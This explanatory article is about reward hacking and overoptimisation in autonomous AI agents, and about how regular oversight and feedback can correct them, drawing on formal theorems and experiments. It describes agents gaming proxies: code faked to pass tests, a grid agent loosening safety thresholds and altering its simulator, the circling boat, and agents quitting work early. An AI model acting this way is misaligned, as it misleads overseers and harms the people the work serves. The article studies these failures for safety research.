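# Oversight and feedback for autonomous AI agents: how unsupervised optimisation of easy targets goes wrong

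## What does it mean for an AI agent to chase an easy target?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts with tools, checks the result and repeats, with few or no human instructions in between. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from vast amounts of it. People use agents to write software, search the web, answer customers and operate computers, and may leave them to work alone for hours. The goal people give an agent is nearly always a simplified version of what they want, so the agent can do well on that goal while the real work stalls or gets worse. The usual remedies are oversight and feedback, in which a person or another system reviews the work and changes what the agent does next.

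### The agent's loop and where a target enters it

Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps and the language model carries out each one, from agents, in which the model decides which step comes next and which tool to use. An agent's basic mechanism is a simple loop. InfoQ's news item *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the one in OpenAI's coding agent, which takes a user's input and has the model produce either a tool call or a reply.

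Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to repair the checkout page. The agent makes a plan, which might begin with finding the code that handles payments. It then opens a file or runs a command. The output, perhaps an error message, is added to the model's input, and the agent revises its plan and repeats the cycle. Anthropic calls such output "ground truth" and considers it crucial at every step, because the agent needs it to assess its progress. The agent usually stops when it finishes the task, but developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of cycles. The agent can also pause at checkpoints to ask a person for feedback.

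Training sets some targets before the loop starts. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and the training software scores each one with a number called the reward, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), divides today's rewards into those that come from a model of human preferences, from another AI system acting as judge, and from an automatic checker such as a set of software tests. A preference model reduces many human values to one score, an AI judge's blind spots carry over into its scores, and a checker that reads only the final answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same score. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that relentless training on user approval, engagement,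 completion rates and benchmark scores leads to cheating, overconfident wrong answers and flattery. He also suspects that each round of such training may distort the model's performance elsewhere.

An agent can also receive a target at run time, as an instruction or a metric. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the prompt as a lossy projection of the user's intent. That intent includes which options the user has already rejected and why, but little of this reaches the prompt. The shop owner may have abolished guest accounts last year after a wave of fraud. An agent told to "make checkout faster" could bring them back, which would follow the prompt to the letter but violate the owner's intent. The paper regards this failure as structurally the same as a bad reward in training. It is easier to repair, though, because the owner can add a sentence to the prompt, whereas a habit from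 training is built into the model.

Finally, a large goal has to be broken into smaller targets, which the agent usually picks and can pick badly. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky's account of a public project that gives agents computers and open-ended goals, describes two OpenAI models that neglected their assigned goals for weeks in favour of spreadsheets. It also describes later models that kept to the task better but often became less effective once they had done the obvious parts.

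### Basic terms

All the examples in this table concern the agent at work on the online shop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True goal | What the people who set the task want, including what they did not write down | Customers can pay, and their old orders stay intact |
| Proxy | A measurable stand-in for the true goal | The number of automated tests that the new code passes |
| Overseer | The person or system that judges an agent's work and can change its target or stop it | The engineer who reads the new code and can refuse it |
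| Feedback | Information from an overseer or the world that changes what the agent does next | The engineer reports that discount codes no longer work, and the agent repairs them |
| External check | A check that reads the result itself, not the agent's account of it | A script that places a trial order on the running site |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well on the proxy in a way its designer did not intend | The agent writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and processes no payments |
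| Overoptimisation | Pushing a proxy past the point where further gains on it reduce the true goal | To cut loading time, the agent removes wasteful code, and then the product photographs |

Researchers have made "reward hacking" precise in more than one way, and the choice of definition decides which cases count. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if a rise in the expected proxy score can never bring a fall in the expected true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a lower bar for the proxy. It starts from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy, and counts the outcome as hacking only when optimisation leaves the agent worse off than the base:

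J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here π is the policy the agent ends up with, R is the true reward, and J is the expected total of R that a policy collects.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose that the checkout works for 60 customers in every 100 before the agent starts. Version A of the new code passes 80 per cent of the tests and works for 90 customers. Version B passes 95 per cent of the tests and works for 70. The test score ranks B above A although B is worse, so the score is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues. But B still works for more customers than the original code, so under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* an agent that delivers B has not hacked anything. If B worked for only 50 customers, both definitions would apply.

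Under the stricter definition, Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can follow any policy, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so if neither function is constant, some change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. Making the proxy narrower or ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes usually doesn't prevent this. The theorem shows only that a harmful policy exists. Whether an agent reaches it depends on how hard and how long the agent searches, and formal models of incomplete targets describe that dependence exactly.

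### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

Economists knew about this problem long before anyone built such agents. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist and adviser at the Bank of England, gave a paper on monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, suggesting that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart described this as a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, but it became Goodhart's law. The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) criticised the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

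Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the mechanism with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. If a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, so births continue and ring sales no longer predict them.

Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in the training of language models. Early on, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs unlike those on which the evaluator learned to judge, and there the superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The survey defines the proxy gap for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as the true value minus the proxy score:

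Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

An answer with a true value of 4 and a score of 9 on the same scale has a gap of −5. Training that uses only the scores will favour this answer over one whose true value and score are both 7.

*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, published the same year by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes a slightly different problem from Goodhart's. One of its examples is the university that hopes for good teaching but rewards publications. Among the causes Kerr listed were a fascination with objective criteria and too much weight on highly visible behaviour, which lead managers to reward what they can easily count. Goodhart's law concerns a measure that tracks the goal until people use it as a target, whereas Kerr's managers reward the wrong thing from the start. An AI agent's target can have either defect.

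Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be sensible. A police department, for example, may need its officers to do a lot of what is effectively social work. This is a fair defence of some human institutions, but it seems to depend on staff whose professional habits and understanding of the organisation's purpose lead them to pursue B without a reward. A developer who rewards an AI agent for A has much less reason to expect B.

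### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published by OpenAI in December 2016, describes the standard example in AI. OpenAI's researchers had used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

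The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It learned to turn in a large circle, timing its movement to knock over the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its average score was still 20 per cent higher than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

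OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race but rewarded it only for points. It assumed that scoring points would go along with finishing, which is reasonable for human players because they already want to finish and pick up points on the way. The assumption failed for an agent whose only reward was points. An overseer who read only the score would have seen an agent that beat human players by a fifth, but a minute of watching the screen would have shown a burning boat going in circles, which anyone could recognise as wrong without expertise. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the behaviour. It offered this as a suggestion for research rather than a result, along with having agents imitate human players or learn from many similar games what a race is normally for.

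That agent learned the game from its score, and nobody could tell it to finish the race. Current agents can read instructions, but *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this solves the problem. The study turned a set of classic safety puzzles, the AI Safety Gridworlds, into text, with a reward that the agent can see and a safety objective that it cannot. Without any training on the puzzles, language models scored high on the visible reward and low on the hidden objective. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward then widened the gap in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models were good enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before finding a safer one. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor more precise credit for individual moves fixed this. Because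 the puzzles are small and their safety objectives are deliberately hidden, the results show that the tendency exists but not how common it is in ordinary work.

### Three failures that look alike

The same bad result can have different causes. Suppose the shop's new checkout rejects foreign cards. The agent may lack the skill to write code for foreign payments. The target may be wrong, because the owner never mentioned foreign customers and the tests use only domestic cards. Or the owner may have explicitly asked for foreign cards, and the agent may have done the domestic ones and stopped. These causes call for different responses, though people often describe them all by saying the agent "didn't do what I asked".

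Researchers can test whether an agent lacks skill by removing every other difficulty. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gives agents that operate websites an accurate plan written by a person, then measures how many of the steps they complete. If an agent knows what to do and still fails, the trouble is in the execution. Feedback helps with missing skill only up to a point. In March 2026 Anthropic described experiments in which one agent built software and another tried it out and reported faults. The reports improved work at the edge of what the builder could do alone, but added unnecessary overhead to work well within its abilities. On work beyond that edge, feedback can show that the agent has failed and that its owner should give the job to somebody else, but it may not produce the missing skill.

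An agent can also appear well behaved because it lacks skill. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, some apparently safe choices reflected a misunderstanding of the puzzle. If an agent leaves a shortcut alone because it has not noticed it, a more capable successor may still find and use it.

The boat race is an example of a **wrong target**, since the agent was highly skilled at what it was doing. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues divided such errors into three types, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same division. In a misweighting error, the target includes the right things in the wrong proportions, as when speed counts for far too much relative to reliability. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity to capture the right idea, such as clicks for satisfaction. A scope error measures the right quantity over too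 small an area, as when tests cover only domestic cards.

When the target is wrong, more feedback of the same kind makes the problem worse, just as every additional point reinforced the boat's circling. Feedback about the true goal helps if it comes from an overseer who can change the target. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises this idea, using feedback to correct a faulty reward function. Under the conditions of its theorem, an agent that fully optimises the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. This guarantees only a minimum, whose value depends on how good the reference policy was.

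Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure that is easy to mistake for a wrong target. The training reward may be sound, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to go along with it and pursues that goal after release. Wang and colleagues list the term among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, while *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats the two as separate bodies of work. The distinction is useful to developers because rewriting a reward that was already correct does not fix the failure.

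An agent can pursue the right target but do only the easier part of it. Agents did this in experiments that Anthropic described, even though the requests did not call for less work. When the building agent had only a short request, it tended to take on too little. It started building without first writing a specification, and its application had fewer features than when another agent had planned the job. Some models also began to wrap up early as they approached what they took to be the limit on how much text they could process at once.

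Feedback is most likely to succeed with this failure, because the missing part is already in the request, the agent may well be able to do it, and an overseer only has to compare the result with the request and name what is absent. The overseer does have to check the whole job, because a check of only the finished part will pass. In a related point about coding agents, Anthropic says that automated tests help verify that software works, but that human review remains crucial for judging whether it fits the system's wider requirements.

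The correction may not last, though. If training rewarded the agent for appearing to finish, its habit of stopping early comes from that wrong target. A person who sends the checkout back will get foreign cards working this time, but will probably have to send the next job back too.

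## Why does a fixed target do more harm the longer it is pursued?

An agent with an incomplete target often does some good at first, because the easy improvements serve both the target and the true goal. It does harm later, when it can raise its score only by sacrificing parts of the true goal that the target leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this shift mathematically and work out when it must happen.

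### A target that names only part of what matters

The model describes the world by L attributes, which together cover everything the person setting the task cares about. A state s is a list of L numbers, one per attribute, and higher numbers are better. The person's utility U(s), meaning how good the state is overall, rises with every attribute. Resources are scarce, so the agent can reach only those states that satisfy

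G(s) ≤ 0

where G, the cost, also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, b_i. The person gives the agent a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and never changes it. The agent then moves the world gradually towards the highest proxy score that the resources allow, or raises the score forever if it has no maximum.

Theorem 1 covers the case in which the world settles into a final state s*. Every attribute k that the proxy leaves out then ends at its minimum:

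s*_k = b_k

Suppose an attribute that the proxy omits had not reached its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly without reducing its score, and use the freed resources for an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the agent cannot have finished optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that driving omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", since the minimum of an attribute may be quite tolerable.

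The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D), and utility is the sum A + B + C + D. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. The paper shows the result as a graph. The values in this table are illustrative rather than taken from the paper, and no attribute is allowed to go below 0.

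| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start the system puts too little effort into revenue and engagement, so shifting more towards them is worthwhile. Gaining one more unit of A reduces C by about 0.3 units. When all four attributes stand at 5, the exchange is one for one and utility is at its peak. By the time A and B reach 7, gaining another unit of A reduces C by seven units. The proxy rises throughout, but utility falls by 3.4 points while the proxy gains its last 0.6. A designer who watched only the proxy would see progress slow and might well let the system run longer.

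Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of the four attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually fell below its starting value each time.

### When the loss has no floor

The system in the table ends up worse than it began, but not disastrously, because its losses stop when C and D reach 0. Even without that floor, the limit on the squares would keep every attribute above −10. Theorem 2 concerns worlds where an omitted attribute can fall much further.

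Its condition is that for every level of utility u, the set of states with

G(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, then full optimisation of any incomplete proxy that rises with its attributes brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also runs the other way. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that an agent can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

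The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Among the possible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can still raise the score by reducing an omitted attribute a little further to increase an included one. The new state must be worth less than u, because no state worth u or more scores higher than the first. An agent that keeps approaching the maximum score will therefore end up in states worth less than u.

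Diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition, given some technical assumptions about how utilities and costs add up. Suppose that revenue and well-being both start at zero, that the first extra unit of revenue destroys one unit of well-being, the second destroys two, and the loss keeps doubling. After ten units of revenue, the system has destroyed 1,023 units of well-being, and its target gives it no reason to stop. If well-being could fall no lower than −10, the exchange would end during the fourth unit. If each unit of revenue always destroyed just one unit of well-being, utility would never change, however long the agent worked. Unbounded loss therefore requires both a worsening exchange rate and an attribute that can fall very far.

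### How much would a safe target have to specify?

One remedy is to write a more complete target. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a lower bound on how much information such a target must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. In their model, a true reward r* between −1 and 1 gives the value of each outcome. The designer fixes a proxy reward r̂ in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy that maximises the proxy.

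Marklund and colleagues measure the result against two baselines. The first is the best value a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the best value a fully capable agent achieves when it maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in, so they expect V̄ to be close to zero and far below the value of the harmless robot. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold, V†, between the two baselines. In their account, the danger comes from competence, because a clumsy agent can't do much damage.

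To stay above the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ q)

The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, q is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the reward at that baseline. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case those of two biased coins that land heads with probability V† and q respectively. The last quantity, p, is attainability. Each outcome has some chance of being brought about by a capable agent aiming for it, averaged over the environments the agent might meet, and p is the highest of these averages.

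With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline q of 0.01, the divergence is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

If p is one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 2.3 million bits.

To see where the multiplication comes from, suppose that all outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be reachable. The designer does not know which one, so the proxy has to pick out a good outcome in every group, which requires at least 2.33 bits per group.

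A safe target is still possible with these values. A person who chooses between two answers supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is laborious but conceivable. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic values are far worse. For a coding agent, one outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, and specifying it might take terabytes. Few such outcomes would be attainable, so the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them. These are rough guesses, and the terabyte figure is extreme because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. For the divergence to reach a terabyte at the same threshold, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

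Marklund and colleagues imagine an electricity company that has a coding agent maintain its grid software, and rewards the agent for fewer outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Recorded outages fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The company could forbid this trick once it knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

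### Why limited optimisation can help

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: an agent can do some good with a very poor target, as long as it does not pursue the target too hard. They add a penalty that keeps the agent close to the harmless uninformed policies, and a setting λ that controls how much weight the proxy gets against that penalty. However few bits the designer can supply, the agent can beat the harmless baseline with some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero. The only requirement is that some uninformed policies sometimes turn out to be better than others.

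The proof uses a proxy that is mostly random noise, with a weak copy of the true reward mixed in. Optimising this proxy slightly helps on average, because the noise has no preferred direction, but optimising it strongly takes the agent to wherever the noise happens to be highest. The theorem does not give a value of λ for a real agent, or show that the proxies people actually write would work as well as this one.

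Experiments had already found that performance on the true goal rose and then fell as optimisation continued. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The researchers needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these judgements to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

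In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would be 1 at d = 2 and nothing at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run with n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found

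R(d) = d(α − β log d)

which falls more slowly after its peak and loses the whole gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

Simple random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall in the gold score. If true quality and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores ten points higher on the proxy is on average five points better, so more optimisation would still help a little. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had some other distribution or another mechanism was at work, such as the proxy being less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

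Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the agent moved but did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

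Later work found the pattern in other methods and tied it to the amount of feedback. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far an agent can usefully go with a given amount of data. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

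√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is how far, in KL divergence, the agent may move from its starting behaviour. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks harm, and only more feedback can raise the ceiling. It raises the ceiling slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by about 40 per cent.

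Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, though for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted almost as well. All these experiments used a model in place of people to score single answers. They are good evidence for the shape of the curve, but the owner of a long-running agent can't use them to work out where that agent's peak lies.

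### Do the assumptions hold for real agents?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe an agent that gets arbitrarily close to the highest possible score, and the information bound of Marklund and colleagues assumes one that reaches it. Real agents have limited time and skill. How much this matters depends on the case. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent's values match theirs except that it gives the crash 1.0.

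Cross and colleagues describe an optimiser that multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(k × value), where k is its power. With this faulty target, a weak optimiser does the signalman's job only slightly badly, but the harm grows with k. If all four settings start out equally likely, the average human value is 0.5 at k = 0. At k = 10, the probability of a crash is 70 per cent and the average falls to 0.26. At k = 50, the probability of a crash is 99 per cent.

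Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reply that designers revise targets all the time and should therefore treat a target as something to update while the agent works. Marklund and colleagues concede that their theorem does not fit many deployed systems, because developers stop the training early and then freeze the model, which no longer explicitly optimises anything. They leave open whether such a system may still behave as if it were maximising a reward.

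The attributes must also compete with one another. Under Skalse and colleagues' strict definition, almost every proxy is hackable when an agent can follow any policy, but they give an example in which leaving an attribute out of the proxy does no harm. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more to the owner. Cleaning one room takes nothing away from another, whereas in the recommendation system every gain in revenue uses up attention. Skalse and colleagues note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies only where returns diminish and costs rise.

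Skalse and colleagues also prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies that differ in what they do. They call their own definition of unhackable "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* sets a weaker standard, and the corrected rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* are unhackable by that standard.

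If competition between attributes causes the harm, a designer could forbid the agent to change anything the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with a suitable proxy, every gain in score is then a gain in utility. But this rule can also prevent any gain. In the first row of the table, the resources are already fully used, so an agent that must leave C and D at 6.78 cannot raise A + B. If C and D were at 5, the agent could raise A and B from 2 to 5, and utility from 14 to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is harder to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

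The model also covers only proxies that leave attributes out. Cross and colleagues report an objection by Neth (2026) that a proxy might take account of every attribute and still be simpler than what people want. They reply that such proxies can be catastrophic too, and they give conditions under which a catastrophic one exists. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic while scoring only one state wrongly, as at the railway junction. Perfect states give some protection. If people regard 200 of 1,000 states as perfect, and the rest are not all equally good, a catastrophic proxy must get at least 201 states wrong. These theorems show that a catastrophic proxy can pass a strict test of accuracy, but not that training is likely to produce one.

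A target can also go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a case in which an agent must pass through an unpleasant step, worth −1, to reach a valuable goal, then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 20, the wait lasts about 100 moves, and the proxy gives 1 point for the unpleasant step because it leads to the goal. A full round earns 21 proxy points in about 102 moves, or 0.2 per move. Staying at the unpleasant step earns 1 per move, so the agent stays there permanently and loses a point of true reward on every move. The theorem covers only this small example, but the mistake is a natural one because people often choose things for what they lead to.

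The information bound's weakest assumption is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People generalise, so someone who has seen one blackout does not need to be told that the next would be bad. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second version of their theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. Attainability then means the chance of reaching any outcome in the group. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together, which would make a group no easier to reach than a single outcome and leave the bound as large as before.

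The conclusion depends heavily on that last step. If a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the agent can reach at least one of them with a probability of 63 per cent, and the bound in the worked example drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Real outcomes presumably lie between these extremes, but the paper contains no measurement of where. A safe fixed target could be impossibly long for one agent and quite short for another, depending on how far knowledge about one outcome carries over to the rest.

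## How can regular feedback keep an agent on course?

An overseer who cannot write a complete target can give the agent an incomplete one for a while, look at the result and then change it. This overseer has to judge only the situations that arise, unlike the designer in Marklund and colleagues' information bound, who fixes the target in advance. In the second half of their paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this feedback is enough to keep utility rising.

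### Keep, replace or switch off

The extended model adds a fixed interval, δ, between checks. At each check, the overseer sees every state the world has passed through so far, then keeps the current target, replaces it with another incomplete one, or switches the agent off. The agent always complies and pursues its current target until the next check.

Proposition 3 covers the worst case, in which the overseer knows only that the agent will raise its score. The overseer can then guarantee nothing better than no change, and does so by switching the agent off immediately. Otherwise the agent might raise revenue by 0.01 an hour while lowering community well-being by 100 an hour, and its score would still go up. Shortening the interval doesn't help, because for any interval there is an agent wasteful enough to do net harm within it.

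Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which changes things no more than its score requires. Formally, no other possible state scores at least as high as the agent's final state while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value and at least one closer. An efficient agent may still reduce community well-being, but only when doing so increases revenue or engagement. The assumption excludes accidental damage, so the results below do not apply to an agent that carelessly deletes the record of old orders while repairing the shop's checkout and gains nothing by it.

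### Choosing the next target

The overseer's choice of target depends on a quantity called sensitivity. For attribute i it is

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂G/∂s_i)

or marginal utility divided by marginal resource cost. It measures how much utility the agent would add by spending one more unit of resources on that attribute.

In the recommendation system, one more unit of any attribute adds 1 to utility. The resource limit applies to the squares of the attribute levels, so a small increase in an attribute at level s uses 2s units of resource per unit of increase, which gives a sensitivity of 1/(2s). The table shows the system optimising revenue and engagement (A + B). It assumes that the system raises A and B equally, takes equally from diversity and well-being (C and D), and moves one unit of distance an hour, measured across all four attributes together.

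| Hours | A and B, each | C and D, each | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.78 | 0.25 | 0.074 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 10.0 | 6.78 | 2 | 0.074 | 0.25 | 17.6 |
| 11.4 | 7 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.5 | 16 |

Under Theorem 3, the overseer should build the target from the attributes that are currently most sensitive, and value them as if all the others stayed at their present levels. If these attributes are strictly more sensitive than the rest, then within some region around the current state, any gain in an efficient agent's score also raises utility. At the start, moving one unit of resources from C or D to A or B gains 0.25 of utility and loses 0.074. These rates change only slightly over a short distance, so such moves keep raising utility for a while.

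A + B is therefore the right target at first. After five hours all four sensitivities are 0.1, so trading one attribute for another can no longer improve the system, and the overseer should stop the agent. If the overseer first checks after A and B have passed 6.78, the system will already be worse than it was before the agent began.

Proposition 4 relates the interval between checks, δ, to the agent's speed. An agent that moves more slowly than speed ε travels less than ε × δ between checks. If every state within that distance lies in the safe region, utility will be higher at the next check. An agent 50 times as fast as the one in the table would reach the best state in six minutes and cancel the whole gain in twelve. An overseer who checked once an hour would find diversity and well-being at zero.

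The safe interval also shrinks as the work nears completion. At the start, the overseer in the table could leave for almost ten hours and still return to a gain. After four hours, utility is 19.9, and leaving for more than two hours would result in a loss. Suppose the overseer still checks every four hours. At the second check, utility has fallen to 19.1 and C and D are the more sensitive pair, so the overseer replaces the target with C + D and the agent moves back. Utility then stays between 19.1 and 20, which is much better than leaving the first target in place. The agent can recover only because the model lets it restore whatever it has used up, whereas a real platform may not win back the users who left.

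Repeating the procedure does not always lead to the best state. For example, if attributes A, B and C are at 4 and D is at 7.21, the first three tie for the highest sensitivity, and a target that can include only two attributes is not guaranteed to raise utility. The overseer has to stop at a utility of 19.2, although 20 is possible.

Proposition 5 removes this limit by also requiring the agent to leave every attribute outside the target unchanged. The overseer then targets the most and least sensitive attributes together. From the original starting point, those could be A and C, which the agent would bring to 5 each, raising utility to 18.8. Doing the same with B and D would raise utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method converges to the best possible state. A late check now only wastes time, because the agent stops once the two attributes balance. However, the target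 has to include things as hard to measure as well-being, and the rule against changing anything else remains hard to enforce.

### Can an overseer meet these conditions?

In the model, the overseer sees the whole state, including the attributes that were too hard to measure to include in the target. A platform's managers can watch revenue on a dashboard but may have to survey users to learn about their well-being. If they run the survey every three months, they check well-being only that often, however often they look at the dashboard.

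The overseer must also know which attributes currently matter most. This is easier than describing everything of value, because a ranking is enough to choose what goes into the target. But priorities can change without an obvious sign. In the table, for example, the score is still rising when A and B stop being the right target.

Experiments with coding agents suggest that the interval between checks matters. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 300 software-repair tasks and had a second language model inspect its recent work and offer guidance every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed on its own, it solved 24 per cent with checks every 3 steps and 14 per cent with checks every 15. Of the 145 it had solved on its own, it solved at least 88 per cent at every interval. The researchers sorted the tasks by a single unaided run, so luck probably explains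 some of the new successes, but it is less likely to explain the difference between intervals.

The monitor was then given an adjustable interval, so it checked less often while the work went well and returned to frequent checks after detecting a serious mistake, which it could block before the agent acted. With this schedule, the agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it had without the monitor. The method relies on the monitor detecting problems, which is harder when the damage is to something it doesn't check.

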